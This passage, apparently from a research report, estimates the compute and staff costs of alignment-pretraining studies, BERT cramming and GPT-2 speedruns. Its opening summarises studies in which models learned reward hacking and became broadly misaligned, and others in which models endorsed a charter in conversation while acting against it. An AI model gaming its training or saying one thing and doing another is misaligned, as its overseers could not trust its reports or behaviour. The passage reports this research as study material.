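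The stories changed answers to questions that resemble them but had little effect elsewhere, which is the most serious evidence against the method, at least in this form. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures of either kind may make the subject more salient to the model, which would explain why even the bad stories sometimes helped.

The result is tentative because the test used only one set of stories and one insertion point, and its 340 million tokens were a sixteenth of what the full-length models were trained on. The test also left out safety training, and the stories might work mainly by making later safety training more effective. Checking this would mean repeating the post-training, which for a reasoning model probably takes far more compute than training on the stories.

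Later studies have found similar limits with other documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships, then finetuned them on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured saving money cut this to 13%, even though the model had seen 190 million tokens about the charter. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

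Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar split between words and behaviour in *Shallow Beliefs*. Their documents presented reward hacking (cheating to get a high score in training) as acceptable, in the hope that a model which later learned to cheat would not become misaligned in other ways. The models spoke more favourably of reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. In a related result, Tice and colleagues found that finetuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four of their main models broadly misaligned, including the one with aligned stories.

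Not all the evidence supports this. Baines and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which training on documents about a model's constitution, the written principles it should follow, improved its behaviour as an agent on new tests, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The content of the documents may matter a great deal, and so may how well they match post-training. Testing this will take many comparisons on capable models. Midtraining uses much less compute per comparison than a full run, but still enough to make repeat runs difficult. Baines and colleagues used one seed for most of their results, citing time and compute.

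## What a whole study costs beyond its reported runs

The table below compares the four lines of work. R marks a figure that the researchers reported or that follows directly from a reported figure, and E marks an estimate made for this report. The costs are for full pretraining runs at $3 per H100-hour.

| Line of work | Parameters | Tokens | Operations per run (6PD) | GPU-hours per run | Standard estimate, H100-hours | Full runs | Cost of full runs |
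|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (Korbak) | 124M (R) | 3.32B (R) | 2.47 × 10^18 (E) | not reported | 1.7 (E) | 18 (R) | $205 (E) |
| Safety pretraining (Maini, Sam) | 1.7B (R) | 600B (R) | 6.12 × 10^21 (E) | 4,608–5,376 H100 (R) | 4,250 (E) | 15 (E) | $207,000–$242,000 (E) |
| Deep Ignorance (O'Brien) | 6.9B (R) | 550B (R) | 2.26 × 10^22 (E) | 15,632 H100 (R) | 15,720 (E) | 4 (R) | $188,000 (E) |
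| Text about AI (Tice) | 6.9B (R) | 550B (R) | 2.26 × 10^22 (E) | 20,000 GH200, with post-training (R) | 15,720 (E) | 4 (R) | $240,000 (E) |

Shorter branched runs and other extras raise the last two totals to $205,000 and $283,000. These figures exclude failed runs and salaries, and only the human-feedback study gives enough detail for even a rough estimate of tuning costs. Records from other projects give some idea of how much these omissions add.

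### Pythia: training the same models four times

The eight Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Pythia* reports that training one model of each size took 136,070 A100-hours, but the paper's total was 544,280, four times as many. The team trained every size on two datasets: the Pile, a public collection of English text, and a copy of it without near-duplicate documents. After releasing these 16 models, they decided the settings weren't consistent enough for controlled experiments and trained all 16 again.

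Three of the model sizes had used batches of 4 million tokens, and the others 2 million. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, had fallen to a tenth of its starting value in the six smaller sizes but to zero in the two largest. The team also wanted more checkpoints from early in training.

The learning-rate mismatch probably took more compute to fix than the batch-size error. The two largest models account for 105,800 of the 136,070 hours, while the three with the wrong batch size account for 10,690. The team calls the mismatch minor, and its findings held when it repeated the analyses on the new models. Comparing the settings files for all eight sizes before the first launch would have taken almost no compute.

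Even 544,280 hours is probably too low. Multiplying by four assumes that both rounds ran at the same speed, but the team added a much faster attention routine before the second round. The team also calculated the hours from the time per training step, which leaves out crashes and restarts. Multiplying by four also leaves out the paper's experiment on gender bias, which repeated the last 7% and 21% of training with altered pronouns.

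If H100s ran at the same share of their peak speed as the A100s, the 544,280 A100-hours would become about 172,000 H100-hours, or $515,000. Training one model of each size would cost $129,000. The team used a single random seed and estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. At the reference price, training one model of each size 25 times would cost about $3.2 million, still far beyond most academic budgets.

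### An itemised account: *No Safe Dose*

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) report their compute use much more fully than most papers do. They trained the same image generator on collections in which 0% to 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe, and the share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4%. They ran the original experiments on H100s and added further checks on GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip.

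| Work (hours reported) | Original experiments, H100-hours | Later checks, GB200-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling training images | 370 | 1,500 |
| Pretraining | 2,581 (21 runs) | 1,000 (11 runs) |
| Finetuning | 235 | not listed separately |
| Generating and scoring images | 201 | 400 |
| Total | 3,387 | 2,900 |

Seven of the first 21 runs belong to the main experiment. Four others tested different text encoders, eight repeated two of the conditions with new seeds, and two used a model three times as large. If all 21 took equally long, the main seven used about 860 H100-hours and cost $2,600. The original experiments cost $10,200 in total, and the later checks cost another $27,600 if a GB200-hour costs $9.52, the B200 price used in the previous section. On these assumptions, the whole study cost nearly 15 times as much as its seven main runs.

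Labelling accounts for much of the later compute. Friedrich and colleagues labelled the whole image collection with three more classifiers to check whether their results depended on which one they used to identify unsafe images. They also labelled 1.5 million real photographs with all four. This labelling took more GPU-hours than the 11 new training runs.

The repeated seeds showed how misleading a single run could be. Models trained without unsafe images averaged between 14.5% and 19.3% unsafe output, depending on the training seed. Models trained with the original 1.2% of unsafe images ranged only from 21.6% to 22.0%. A team that trained one model of each kind could therefore have measured an effect anywhere from 2 to 8 points.

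The exact spread is uncertain because the first row and first column of the published results are identical for both conditions, which looks like a copying error. In the later checks, two seeds agreed to within 0.4 points. But the same two seeds had given the filtered model its lowest rates the first time, so they may understate the variation.

None of the four lines of work repeated a full pretraining run with a new seed. Comparing two models the size of SafeLM using three seeds per model instead of one would take four more runs and cost another $55,000 to $65,000.

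Even this account lists no failed or exploratory runs, although the acknowledgements mention early experiments and the paper describes a finetuning schedule that ruined one model's images.

### How much development adds

The best measurements for language models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops the OLMo models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) counted 813 development runs for models of up to 13 billion parameters. These runs, which included tuning and tests of data mixtures, took 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours. Work on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models caused about 70% of the runs' environmental impact, so the institute did much of its testing at close to full scale.

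*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development of the next generation, Olmo 3, took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%. It describes this as a rise from about 50% of total compute, but the rise was steeper than that. The 2025 paper put development at about half the impact of final training, which makes it a third of the combined energy use. Measured in GPU-hours, its share was 41%.

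Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's pretraining stage and 97.5% in midtraining and data mixing, where the institute used 39 GPU-hours on experiments for every GPU-hour of the final runs. Alignment researchers who switch to midtraining to save compute may see a similar pattern, because each run uses much less but they'll probably want many more of them.

Projects that try something new can need far more development. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The whole project took about 3 million GPU-hours, divided roughly as follows:

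- design and tuning: 71%
- ablations (runs that change one ingredient to see whether it matters) and safety analyses: 11%
- failed runs: 10%
- debugging: 4%
- final training: just under 4%

The 1,472 failed runs were mostly short. The 80 ablations used slightly more compute in total than the failed runs because many were long pretraining runs. Moshi's text model, which followed a more standard recipe, needed much less development relative to its final run.

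Company accounts show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares three companies' research spending with the estimated cost of training their released models. These figures are less certain than the measured ones because they depend on assumed prices and chip utilisation. They also depend on which models are counted. Leaving out MiniMax's video models would cut its final-run share from 22.6% to 12.2%.

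| Project | Share used by final runs | Total divided by final runs (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo models, 2025 paper | 59% of GPU-hours | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining only | 31.5% of GPU-hours | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3, all stages | 17.8% of GPU-hours | 5.6 |
| Moshi, text model only | 15.5% of GPU-hours | 6.5 |
| Moshi, whole project | under 4% of GPU-hours | over 25 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% of spending | 4.4 |
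| Z.ai | 12.3% of spending | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% of spending | 10.4 |

The higher ratios probably don't apply to alignment pretraining. Kyutai and the companies were developing new recipes, whereas SafeLM took most of its recipe from SmolLM2, and Tice's group took theirs from Deep Ignorance. Alignment papers also report many runs that a company would count as development, such as training on partial versions of the final corpus.

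The 2025 OLMo paper (1.7), Pythia's retraining (2) and Olmo 3's pretraining stage (3.2) are better guides. The $476,000 Deep Ignorance contract is in the same range, at 2.3 times the estimated cost of the released models. A team that borrows a working recipe might budget two to three times the cost of its planned runs, though this is a judgement from only four cases. Very small models are an exception. Korbak's whole study probably cost 6 to 28 times as much as its main runs, because cheap runs leave room for more tuning.

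The Olmo 3 ratios also leave out the compute for generating synthetic data, which took another 4.9 million die-hours on AMD MI250X cards. Adjusted for peak speed, that is roughly 940,000 H100-hours, nearly two-thirds as many as all the final runs took.

Evaluation can also become expensive if a study has to test whether an effect persists after a model is trained to reason. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, preference training and reinforcement learning took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or $30,000, excluding an earlier stage shared with the non-reasoning version. The simpler post-training in Tice's study cost about $700 per model.

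### Staff time and AI agents

Salaries can easily exceed the cost of compute. Geodesic Research's funding proposal for six months of work budgeted about $330,000 for three researchers and $120,000 for an operations hire. Each researcher would cost about $18,300 per month, which is more than the cost of one full SafeLM run but less than half the cost of training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Ten days of one researcher's pay would cover all the compute estimated for Korbak's study.

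The UK's AI Security Institute had given Geodesic about $500,000 worth of H100 time for the first quarter of 2026, and according to the proposal, the bottleneck is staffing, not compute. But O'Brien, who works at Geodesic, wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic had wanted to study scaling laws for data filtering (how its effects change as models grow) and lacked the compute. He hoped they could start in 2026, though perhaps not until the second half.

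Both accounts could be true, because a scaling study needs far more compute than a comparison at one size. Training filtered and unfiltered versions of all eight Pythia sizes on 550 billion tokens each would take 113,000 H100-hours, or $340,000, by the standard estimate. That excludes tuning and repeats. The smallest models might know too little biology to show an effect. Adding a pair of 32-billion-parameter models would cost another $440,000.

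AI agents can already do some of the staff's work. O'Brien reports in forum comments that he has had no problems using Anthropic's Claude Fable to launch and monitor training runs. He and his colleagues spend about an hour writing a detailed plan for the agent and set up custom checks on its work. He thinks the benefit is significant, but that this may be partly because long training runs leave the team with time to spare. Friedrich and colleagues also had language models submit their jobs, but did the evaluation and interpretation themselves.

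Fable's safeguards interfere with one kind of work, ambitious attempts to speed up training. They especially flag analysis of GPU profiling traces, which record how long each operation takes on the chip. Those tasks go to Opus, another Anthropic model, and O'Brien doesn't yet know how much difference this makes.

The agents can save researchers time on routine supervision, but the safeguards restrict help with profiling, the usual way to find out which parts of a run take the most time. That help could save a lot of GPU time. For example, each full-length model in Tice's study would have taken about a fifth less GPU time at the speed of the Deep Ignorance runs.

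Cheaper labour could also raise total compute use. Morrison, Smith and Strubell expect automated research systems to add to the cost of experimentation, and a team that can launch runs with little effort may well launch more. Neither O'Brien nor Friedrich and colleagues measured the hours that agents saved, so there is no basis yet for estimating the saving.

### What a paper should disclose

Readers may want to know what a study cost to carry out, or what it would cost to repeat. These can differ greatly. The main Deep Ignorance comparison needs two runs, or $94,000, for a team that already has the filtered data and the training settings, but the original team had a contract for $476,000. A useful cost statement would let readers work out both figures. It would include:

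- **The chip and what counts as one GPU.** The Turku group's hours halve if an AMD card counts as one GPU instead of two.
- **Measured hours for every run, including restarts.** For Korbak's study, which lists neither chips nor hours, the plausible range is 4 to 25 A100-hours per run.
- **Speed, and how the team calculated it.** Utilisation figures are comparable only if teams measure against the same peak speed, which the two 6.9-billion-parameter studies didn't.
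- **How much text each labelling or rewriting model processed.** Without this, the estimate for one of SafeLM's scorers runs from $17 to $17,500.
- **Reused models and checkpoints.** These lower the bill for the original team, and for anyone else only if they are public.
- **Tuning, failed and unreported runs.** Morrison, Smith and Strubell suggest that developers give at least a simple multiple of the final training cost. López-Rauhut and colleagues call for a breakdown by project stage.
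- **The price per GPU-hour and who paid it.** Donated or publicly funded time may cost the team nothing, but someone repeating the work may have to rent it.

Teams could collect most of this automatically. For Moshi, the compute for each run was its duration multiplied by its number of GPUs, and it was harder to work out afterwards what each run had been for. Labelling each run at launch, for example as "tuning", "ablation" or "final", would make that much easier.

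## BERT in a day: the academic-budget recipe and cramming

Researchers were looking for ways to pretrain language models on small budgets well before anyone tried alignment pretraining. From 2018, much of language research relied on BERT, a Google model that few universities could afford to train. Two groups later worked out how to train a model close to BERT in a day, the first on one server and the second on a single graphics card. Better models have since replaced theirs, but many of their methods for saving compute are still in use, and Deep Ignorance used a later model based on BERT for part of its filtering.

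### How BERT works and what it cost

The models in the earlier sections are decoders. At each position, a decoder uses only the text that comes before, so it can write by predicting a token, adding it and repeating. BERT is an encoder, which uses the text on both sides of each position. An encoder can't learn by predicting the next token, because that token is already in its input.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to fill in hidden words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts each one from the surrounding text. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the mask symbol doesn't appear in the text the model sees in later use.

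The finished encoder turns a passage into numbers that a small added layer can use, for example to decide whether a film review is positive. Users finetune the model on labelled examples of their task, which took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on one of Google's cloud AI processors (TPUs). BERT-base, the smaller version, averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tests, compared with 75.1 for OpenAI's first GPT, a decoder of about the same size.

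Pretraining took four days on 16 TPU chips for BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, and four days on 64 chips for BERT-large, which has 340 million. Each model read 256 million sequences, nine-tenths of them 128 tokens long and the rest 512. For BERT-base, the arithmetic is:

- 256 million × (0.9 × 128 + 0.1 × 512) = 42.6 billion tokens
- 6 × 110 million × 42.6 billion = 2.8 × 10^19 operations
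- by the standard estimate: 20 H100-hours, or $59

BERT-large comes to 60 H100-hours, or $181. (Later papers often repeat that BERT went through its corpus of 3.3 billion words 40 times. That fits only if every sequence had 512 tokens, which would triple these costs.)

*Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) describes training BERT in 12 days on a cluster of 256 Nvidia T4 cards, with a hardware budget of about $600,000. The paper calls 12 days a reasonable training time for an academic setting.

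### Eight graphics cards for a day

In *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget*, Izsak, Berchansky and Levy (2021) limited training to 24 hours on one server with eight Nvidia Titan V cards, each with 12 gigabytes of memory. They estimated that a run cost $50 to $100 at the cloud prices of the time.

They first made training faster. On this server, Google's code would have needed nearly 6 days for BERT-base and 26 days for BERT-large. The group's code could train BERT-large on the same number of sequences in 8.3 days with batches of 256, and in 2.7 days with batches of 4,096. Large batches save time because the cards exchange gradients and update the parameters only once per batch.

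Several smaller changes also saved time or memory:

- Every sequence has 128 tokens. This reduces padding and leaves memory for a larger model, but the finished model can't read a long passage in one go.
- The model no longer has to guess whether two passages were neighbours in the original text, a second exercise that Devlin's group had included.
- The program computes predictions only for the hidden tokens, merges small operations and uses a faster normalisation routine. Together these saved 7% of the training time, or 1.75 hours out of 24.
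- The program hides the words in ten copies of the corpus beforehand and keeps all the data in memory, so the cards don't wait for the disk.
- The group held back only 0.5% of the text for validation and checked the loss on it every half hour, which left nearly all the time for training.

The academic-budget recipe uses BERT-large, even though a day is too short to finish training it, because earlier research had found that larger models tend to do better than smaller ones after the same number of hours of training.

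The learning-rate schedule was especially important. Training normally raises the learning rate during a short warmup and then lowers it to zero by the end of the run. If the schedule is set for nine days but the run stops after one, the parameters are still changing in large steps when training ends. The group tried schedules of one, three and nine days, and those that reached zero at the end of the 24 hours did clearly better.

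After a day of training, the best settings reached a validation loss of 1.717. With BERT's original settings, the base model reached 2.050 and the large model 2.318, so the larger model helped only with the new settings. The five best combinations of settings had losses within 0.006 of each other, which suggests that the exact values don't matter much within the right range.

Finding that region took far more compute than the final run. The group tested 108 combinations of batch size, learning rate, warmup and schedule length. They stopped the worst after 3 hours, kept the better half of the rest after 12, and ran those for the full day. If the first cut removed only the 27 combinations without warmup, the search took

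(27 × 3) + (81 × 12) + (40 × 12) = 1,533 server-hours, or 64 days

At $50 to $100 per day, that is $3,200 to $6,400, but other groups can reuse the settings. When Izsak and colleagues trained a model on French Wikipedia without retuning anything, it scored 78.5% on a French inference test, compared with 79.1% for a French BERT that others had trained on the same text. This is encouraging for studies that change the training data, which need settings that work on more than one corpus.

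The English model averaged 81.1 on GLUE, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base and 83.0 for BERT-large. The group measured how its changes affected speed and loss, but didn't retrain without each change to measure its effect on the GLUE score.

GLUE averages are also hard to compare between papers. BERT-base scored 79.6 in the original paper and 81.5 here, mostly because the group finetuned it on a large related task before some of the small ones. That 1.9-point difference is nearly five times the gap between the two models.

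### One graphics card for a day

In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) set a tighter limit of one graphics card for one day. They could use any raw text and any transformer, but no pretrained model, even to filter the data. Preparing the text didn't count towards the day. To keep careful finetuning from making up for weak pretraining, they used the same finetuning settings on every GLUE task and made at most five passes over each task's examples.

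The cramming experiments used three Nvidia cards: the consumer RTX 2080 Ti from 2018 and two workstation cards from 2020. The scores below come from the paper's final version, published in 2023.

| Card | Operations available in a day at peak speed (reported) | Tokens read by the crammed model (reported) | GLUE, original BERT recipe stopped after a day (reported) | GLUE, crammed model (reported) | Standard estimate for the crammed model |
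|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 5 × 10^18 | 4.3B | 54.8 | 79.2 | 2 H100-hours, $6 |
| A4000 | 8 × 10^18 | 4.5B | 54.9 | 79.2 | 2 H100-hours, $6 |
| A6000 | 13 × 10^18 | 8.7B | 54.8 | 80.4 | 4 H100-hours, $12 |

Under the same rules, the fully trained BERT-base scored 81.0, and a BERT with no pretraining scored 45.5. The A6000 model therefore gained 98% of the benefit of full pretraining, and the 2080 Ti model gained 95%. Most of the A6000 model's remaining gap comes from CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. The gap was larger on SuperGLUE, a harder set of tests, where the A6000 model scored 54.2 and BERT-base scored 56.6.

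By the same count of peak operations, the server that Izsak's group used could have done 86 × 10^18 operations in a day, and the chips that trained the original BERT-base could have done 680 × 10^18 in four days. The two training runs actually used much more similar amounts of compute. Izsak's model read about 12 billion tokens, which comes to 25 × 10^18 operations (17 H100-hours, or $51), and BERT-base took about 28 × 10^18.

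That implies utilisation was 29% for Izsak's run and 4% for BERT-base. The second figure is rough, because it would be 13% if every sequence had 512 tokens, and the peak speed may be for a newer TPU than Google used. Still, much of the saving in the 2021 recipe seems to have come from using more of the chips' peak speed.

Izsak's recipe did badly on a single card, with a fifteenth of the budget it was tuned for. It averaged 73.6 on the A6000. On the 2080 Ti, its 340-million-parameter model was trained on only 1.2 billion tokens in the time available, and finetuning failed on some tasks. Geiping and Goldstein attribute most of the drop to fitting such a large model onto these cards.

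### Why changing the architecture barely helped

Researchers have proposed many variations on the transformer that are meant to train faster. Geiping and Goldstein show loss curves for 16 versions, including deeper, shallower, wider and narrower ones, each trained for one day. All of them finished with a loss of about 1.9.

This happens because two effects nearly cancel. The loss curves were erratic for the first billion tokens. After that, when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens, they had the same shape and differed only by a horizontal shift. This means one model needs a constant multiple of another's tokens to reach the same loss. If that multiple is k, the loss depends only on D/k, where D is the number of tokens the model has read.

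k depended almost entirely on the number of parameters and hardly at all on the architecture. A smaller model has a higher k because it needs more tokens to reach the same loss, but it can also read more tokens on the same compute budget. With C operations, a model with P parameters can read D = C/(6P) tokens. Halving P therefore doubles D and nearly doubles k, so D/k and the loss barely change.

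The results still follow the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues found with much larger budgets, in that performance depends on model size and barely on shape, and each compute budget has a best size. At this budget, picking the best size brought only a small gain.

If k depends only on size, it helps to make each training step faster without changing the number of parameters much, because the model reads more tokens in the same time and needs no more than before. Geiping and Goldstein removed the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), simplified the output layer and computed predictions only at the hidden positions. They also hid 25% of tokens instead of 15%, partly because the resulting matrices have dimensions that suit the hardware. Using fewer attention heads (parallel units that each compare tokens in their own way) was also faster, but it lowered the finetuned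 scores, so they kept all 12.

### Schedule, data and more compute

As in the 2021 recipe, the learning rate had to reach zero just as the day ended. The best schedule rose slowly for much of the run and then fell quickly. Batches started small, which gave faster progress early on, and grew to 8,192 sequences by 60% of the way through the run. The pair also turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a model during training to stop it from memorising its data. A crammed model has little chance to memorise anything because it sees each passage only once.

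They switched the training data from BERT's books and Wikipedia to the Pile. They dropped any passage with more than one token for every four characters, which removes leftover web code, and put passages with short sentences first.

To see what mattered, they undid one group of changes at a time on the A6000, keeping only the few that training needed to work at all:

- all changes: 80.4
- BERT's original data: 78.6
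- minimal changes to the architecture: 78.3
- minimal changes to the training settings: 78.0

Each group added about two points. Fully restoring BERT's training settings gave a score of 50.5, and restoring its architecture made training fail. The high learning rate works only if the model normalises its activations before each layer instead of after it, so the two changes have to be evaluated together.

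In the data experiments, the filter raised the GLUE average on C4, another collection of web text, from 75.9 to 79.3. But 93% of that gain came from one test, CoLA, where the score rose from 16.0 to 44.9, while the other scores hardly moved. An alignment study that reports a single average over several tests could easily mistake a swing in one unstable test for an effect of its data.

The 2022 version also tested the recipe with 16 times the compute, on eight A6000s for two days. The GLUE average rose from 78.6 to 79.8, or to 80.6 without a limit on the size of each update. The improved 2023 recipe reached 80.4 on one card in one day. A few months of work on the recipe therefore raised the score about as much as 16 times the compute did, at least on these tests, where the models were already close to BERT's level.

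### Later encoders

*MosaicBERT* (2023), from the company MosaicML, combined a faster attention routine, lower-precision normalisation and code that skips padding. On eight A100s, its 137-million-parameter model reached a GLUE average of 79.6 in 1.13 hours, for about $20. It reached 83.2 in 4.6 hours, while a standard BERT-base on the same data and hardware took 11.5 hours. Adjusted for the H100's higher peak speed, the two MosaicBERT runs would cost about $9 and $35 at the reference price.

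These runs use little enough compute to be repeated, and the MosaicBERT team trained both models with five random seeds in its main comparison. Scores on the small GLUE tasks varied a lot between seeds, and the differences between the two models were clear mainly on tasks with over 100,000 training examples.

The academic recipe is most useful as a fixed background for testing one change, as a more recent experiment shows. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) compares 51.5-million-parameter BERT models that differ only in whether the same words are hidden each time a passage repeats. The training code builds on Izsak's recipe, and each of the three versions was pretrained with three seeds. The results favour varied masks, whereas Izsak's group used ten fixed masked copies of the data because they expected little benefit from more. If the sequences have 128 tokens, each run takes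 about 11 H100-hours by the standard estimate, and all nine runs cost about $300.

Researchers have also applied cramming beyond language. *Cramming Protein Language Model Training in 24 GPU Hours* reports that a 67-million-parameter protein sequence model, trained for one day on one GPU, matched a far larger model on tests of how mutations affect proteins.

The best encoders, by contrast, use much more compute. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) trained ModernBERT, which can read 8,192 tokens at once, on 2 trillion tokens, about 47 times as many as BERT. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained two models on 2 trillion tokens each and compared them with earlier encoders. RewardBench, in the last column, tests whether a finetuned model can pick the better of two replies to a request.

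| Encoder | Parameters (reported) | Standard estimate, H100-hours | Cost | GLUE (reported) | RewardBench (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 20 | $59 | 84.7 | 59.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149M | 1,240 | $3,700 | 88.4 | 68.0 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395M | 3,290 | $9,900 | 90.4 | 72.8 |
| UltraBERT, small | 152M | 1,270 | $3,800 | 89.5 | 73.0 |
| UltraBERT, large | 380M | 3,170 | $9,500 | 91.0 | 78.8 |

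The UltraBERT rows leave out the 1.3-billion-parameter encoder that taught both models. It probably trained on 5 trillion tokens, which would add about 27,000 H100-hours, or $81,000. Google donated most of the computing time. (BERT-base scores higher here than in the cramming paper because Park's comparison allows much more tuning on each task.)

ModernBERT-base takes more than 60 times the compute of BERT-base to gain 3.7 points on GLUE, though it gains more on RewardBench. The gains from more pretraining also seem to have a limit for encoders. Park and colleagues trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found that their finetuned scores stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion, even though the loss kept falling. A decoder they tested the same way kept improving.

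*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that models trained first to predict the next token and then to fill in hidden words did better than models trained only to fill in hidden words. This suggests that a team could save compute by starting from an existing decoder and skipping most of the pretraining. That works well for making a useful encoder, but studies of training data would still have to start from scratch.

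### Encoders as data filters

In alignment pretraining, encoders have been most useful for scoring documents. Park and colleagues cite several studies in which small finetuned encoders match much larger decoders on well-defined tasks. The Carnegie Mellon scorers fit that pattern, with a 434-million-parameter model doing as well as or better than one with 7 billion.

A team that wants a filter has no reason to pretrain its own encoder. Finetuning ModernBERT-large for the Deep Ignorance filter cost about $13 by the standard estimate, whereas pretraining it would have cost $9,900. The one-day models would also be awkward to use as filters because they were trained on 128-token sequences, so a team would have to cut each document into dozens of pieces.

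Newer encoders could make filtering either cheaper or more accurate, and the accuracy is probably worth more. The smaller UltraBERT matches ModernBERT-large on RewardBench with 38% of the parameters. Using it instead of ModernBERT-large on the 88 billion tokens that the Deep Ignorance blocklist flagged would save about 30 H100-hours by the standard estimate, or less than $100. The larger UltraBERT costs about as much to run as ModernBERT-large and scores 6 points higher on RewardBench. It might improve filters that have to judge behaviour as well as topic, although it still picks the wrong reply about a fifth of the time.

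### What an encoder can show about training data

A team could also train one cheap encoder on ordinary text and another on altered text, then compare them. But most of the measures in the main studies wouldn't work, because encoders don't write text in the usual way. They produce no passages to score for toxicity and no replies to harmful requests. Refusal training and SafeBeam have no obvious equivalent for encoders either.

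Finetuned scores are a poor substitute because finetuning teaches the model too much. SST-2 tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive. After finetuning on its 67,000 examples, the BERT with no pretraining got 79.9%, compared with 92.0% for the fully trained one. If finetuning can make up for the lack of pretraining to that extent, it could easily hide the effect of removing a few per cent of the corpus.

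Park and colleagues similarly found that changing the data mixture during training barely affected finetuned performance. They suggest that the mixture affects which words a model predicts but has little effect on the knowledge of language that finetuning builds on.

If so, the predictions themselves are the better place to look. Three kinds of test seem feasible, though none of the four lines of alignment work has tried them on encoders:

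- Hide a word in a sentence such as "The AI decided to ___ its developers" and compare how probable each model finds "help" and "deceive". This measures the associations that the corpus taught, with no finetuning.
- Freeze the model and train a very simple classifier on its activations, as Sam and colleagues did with their decoders.
- Put a multiple-choice question to the model with the answer hidden, and compare the probabilities of the options. Park's 1.3-billion-parameter encoder could answer questions this way without finetuning, apparently because 2.5% of its training text consisted of instructions.

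Some evidence suggests that the first approach would work even on a model trained in a day. Izsak and colleagues found that their model, given only a small number of labelled film reviews, did much better when they phrased the task as filling in a blank.

The third approach would probably fail on small encoders if the questions need detailed knowledge, since even SafeLM may be too small to answer those. Two-option questions about how an AI should behave need less knowledge, but a model with 110 million parameters might not interpret the scenarios correctly.

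Results from crammed models also may not apply to fully trained ones. Geiping and Goldstein showed their models do about as well on standard tests, but they say it is unclear whether biases, fairness and robustness carry over. These are close to the properties alignment researchers want to measure.

Encoders aren't any cheaper, which is the strongest reason to use something else. Training a crammed model on the A6000 takes 5.7 × 10^18 operations, more than twice as many as one of Korbak's runs, which produced a decoder of about the same size. Comparing two corpora with five seeds each would cost $120 by the standard estimate, or about $270 at the 18% utilisation estimated for Korbak's runs. The same ten runs with Korbak's models would cost about $110. A decoder also learns from every token it reads, while a crammed encoder learns only from the quarter that are hidden. The decoder's output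 can go through the same tests as a larger model's.

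## GPT-2-class models trained on one machine

The decoders in Korbak's study have the same architecture as GPT-2 small, and many programmers have tried to train a model of that size as quickly as possible on one server. The usual server has eight H100s and rents for $24 an hour at the reference price. The open projects llm.c, the modded-nanogpt speedrun and nanochat provide complete recipes, and all three descend from Andrej Karpathy's teaching code. Reproducing GPT-2 small with his earlier program *nanoGPT* took about four days on eight A100s.

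### Three recipes and their targets

Karpathy's llm.c is about 4,000 lines of C and CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's chips, according to Willison. Training on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, takes 45 minutes on eight H100s, or 6 H100-hours ($18). The standard estimate for this run is 5.2 H100-hours, so llm.c reaches about 35% utilisation, nearly twice the 18% estimated for Korbak's code. Karpathy also used llm.c to reproduce the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in 24 hours. That run cost $672 according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, or $576 at the reference price.

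The programmer Keller Jordan turned the smaller run into a contest called the speedrun. Contestants race to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of held-out FineWeb text, using eight H100s. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. According to an early-2025 copy of the contest's documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants can change almost anything about the model and the training except the text. They must also submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

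The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 3 minutes in early 2025. In April 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that by March 36 contributors had set 77 records and the time was down to 1.43 minutes. On 28 October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds, beating the previous record of 39.9 seconds.

Brunborg's method trains a language model that relies on a lookup table. The server's CPUs build the table from 37 billion tokens of training text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Much of its knowledge is therefore stored in the table and not in its parameters. A study of data filtering would have to filter the table too, and even then the result would be weak evidence about ordinary language models,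 which have no such table. The 39.9-second recipe already includes a large, similar table, so alignment researchers would do better to start from an older record without one.

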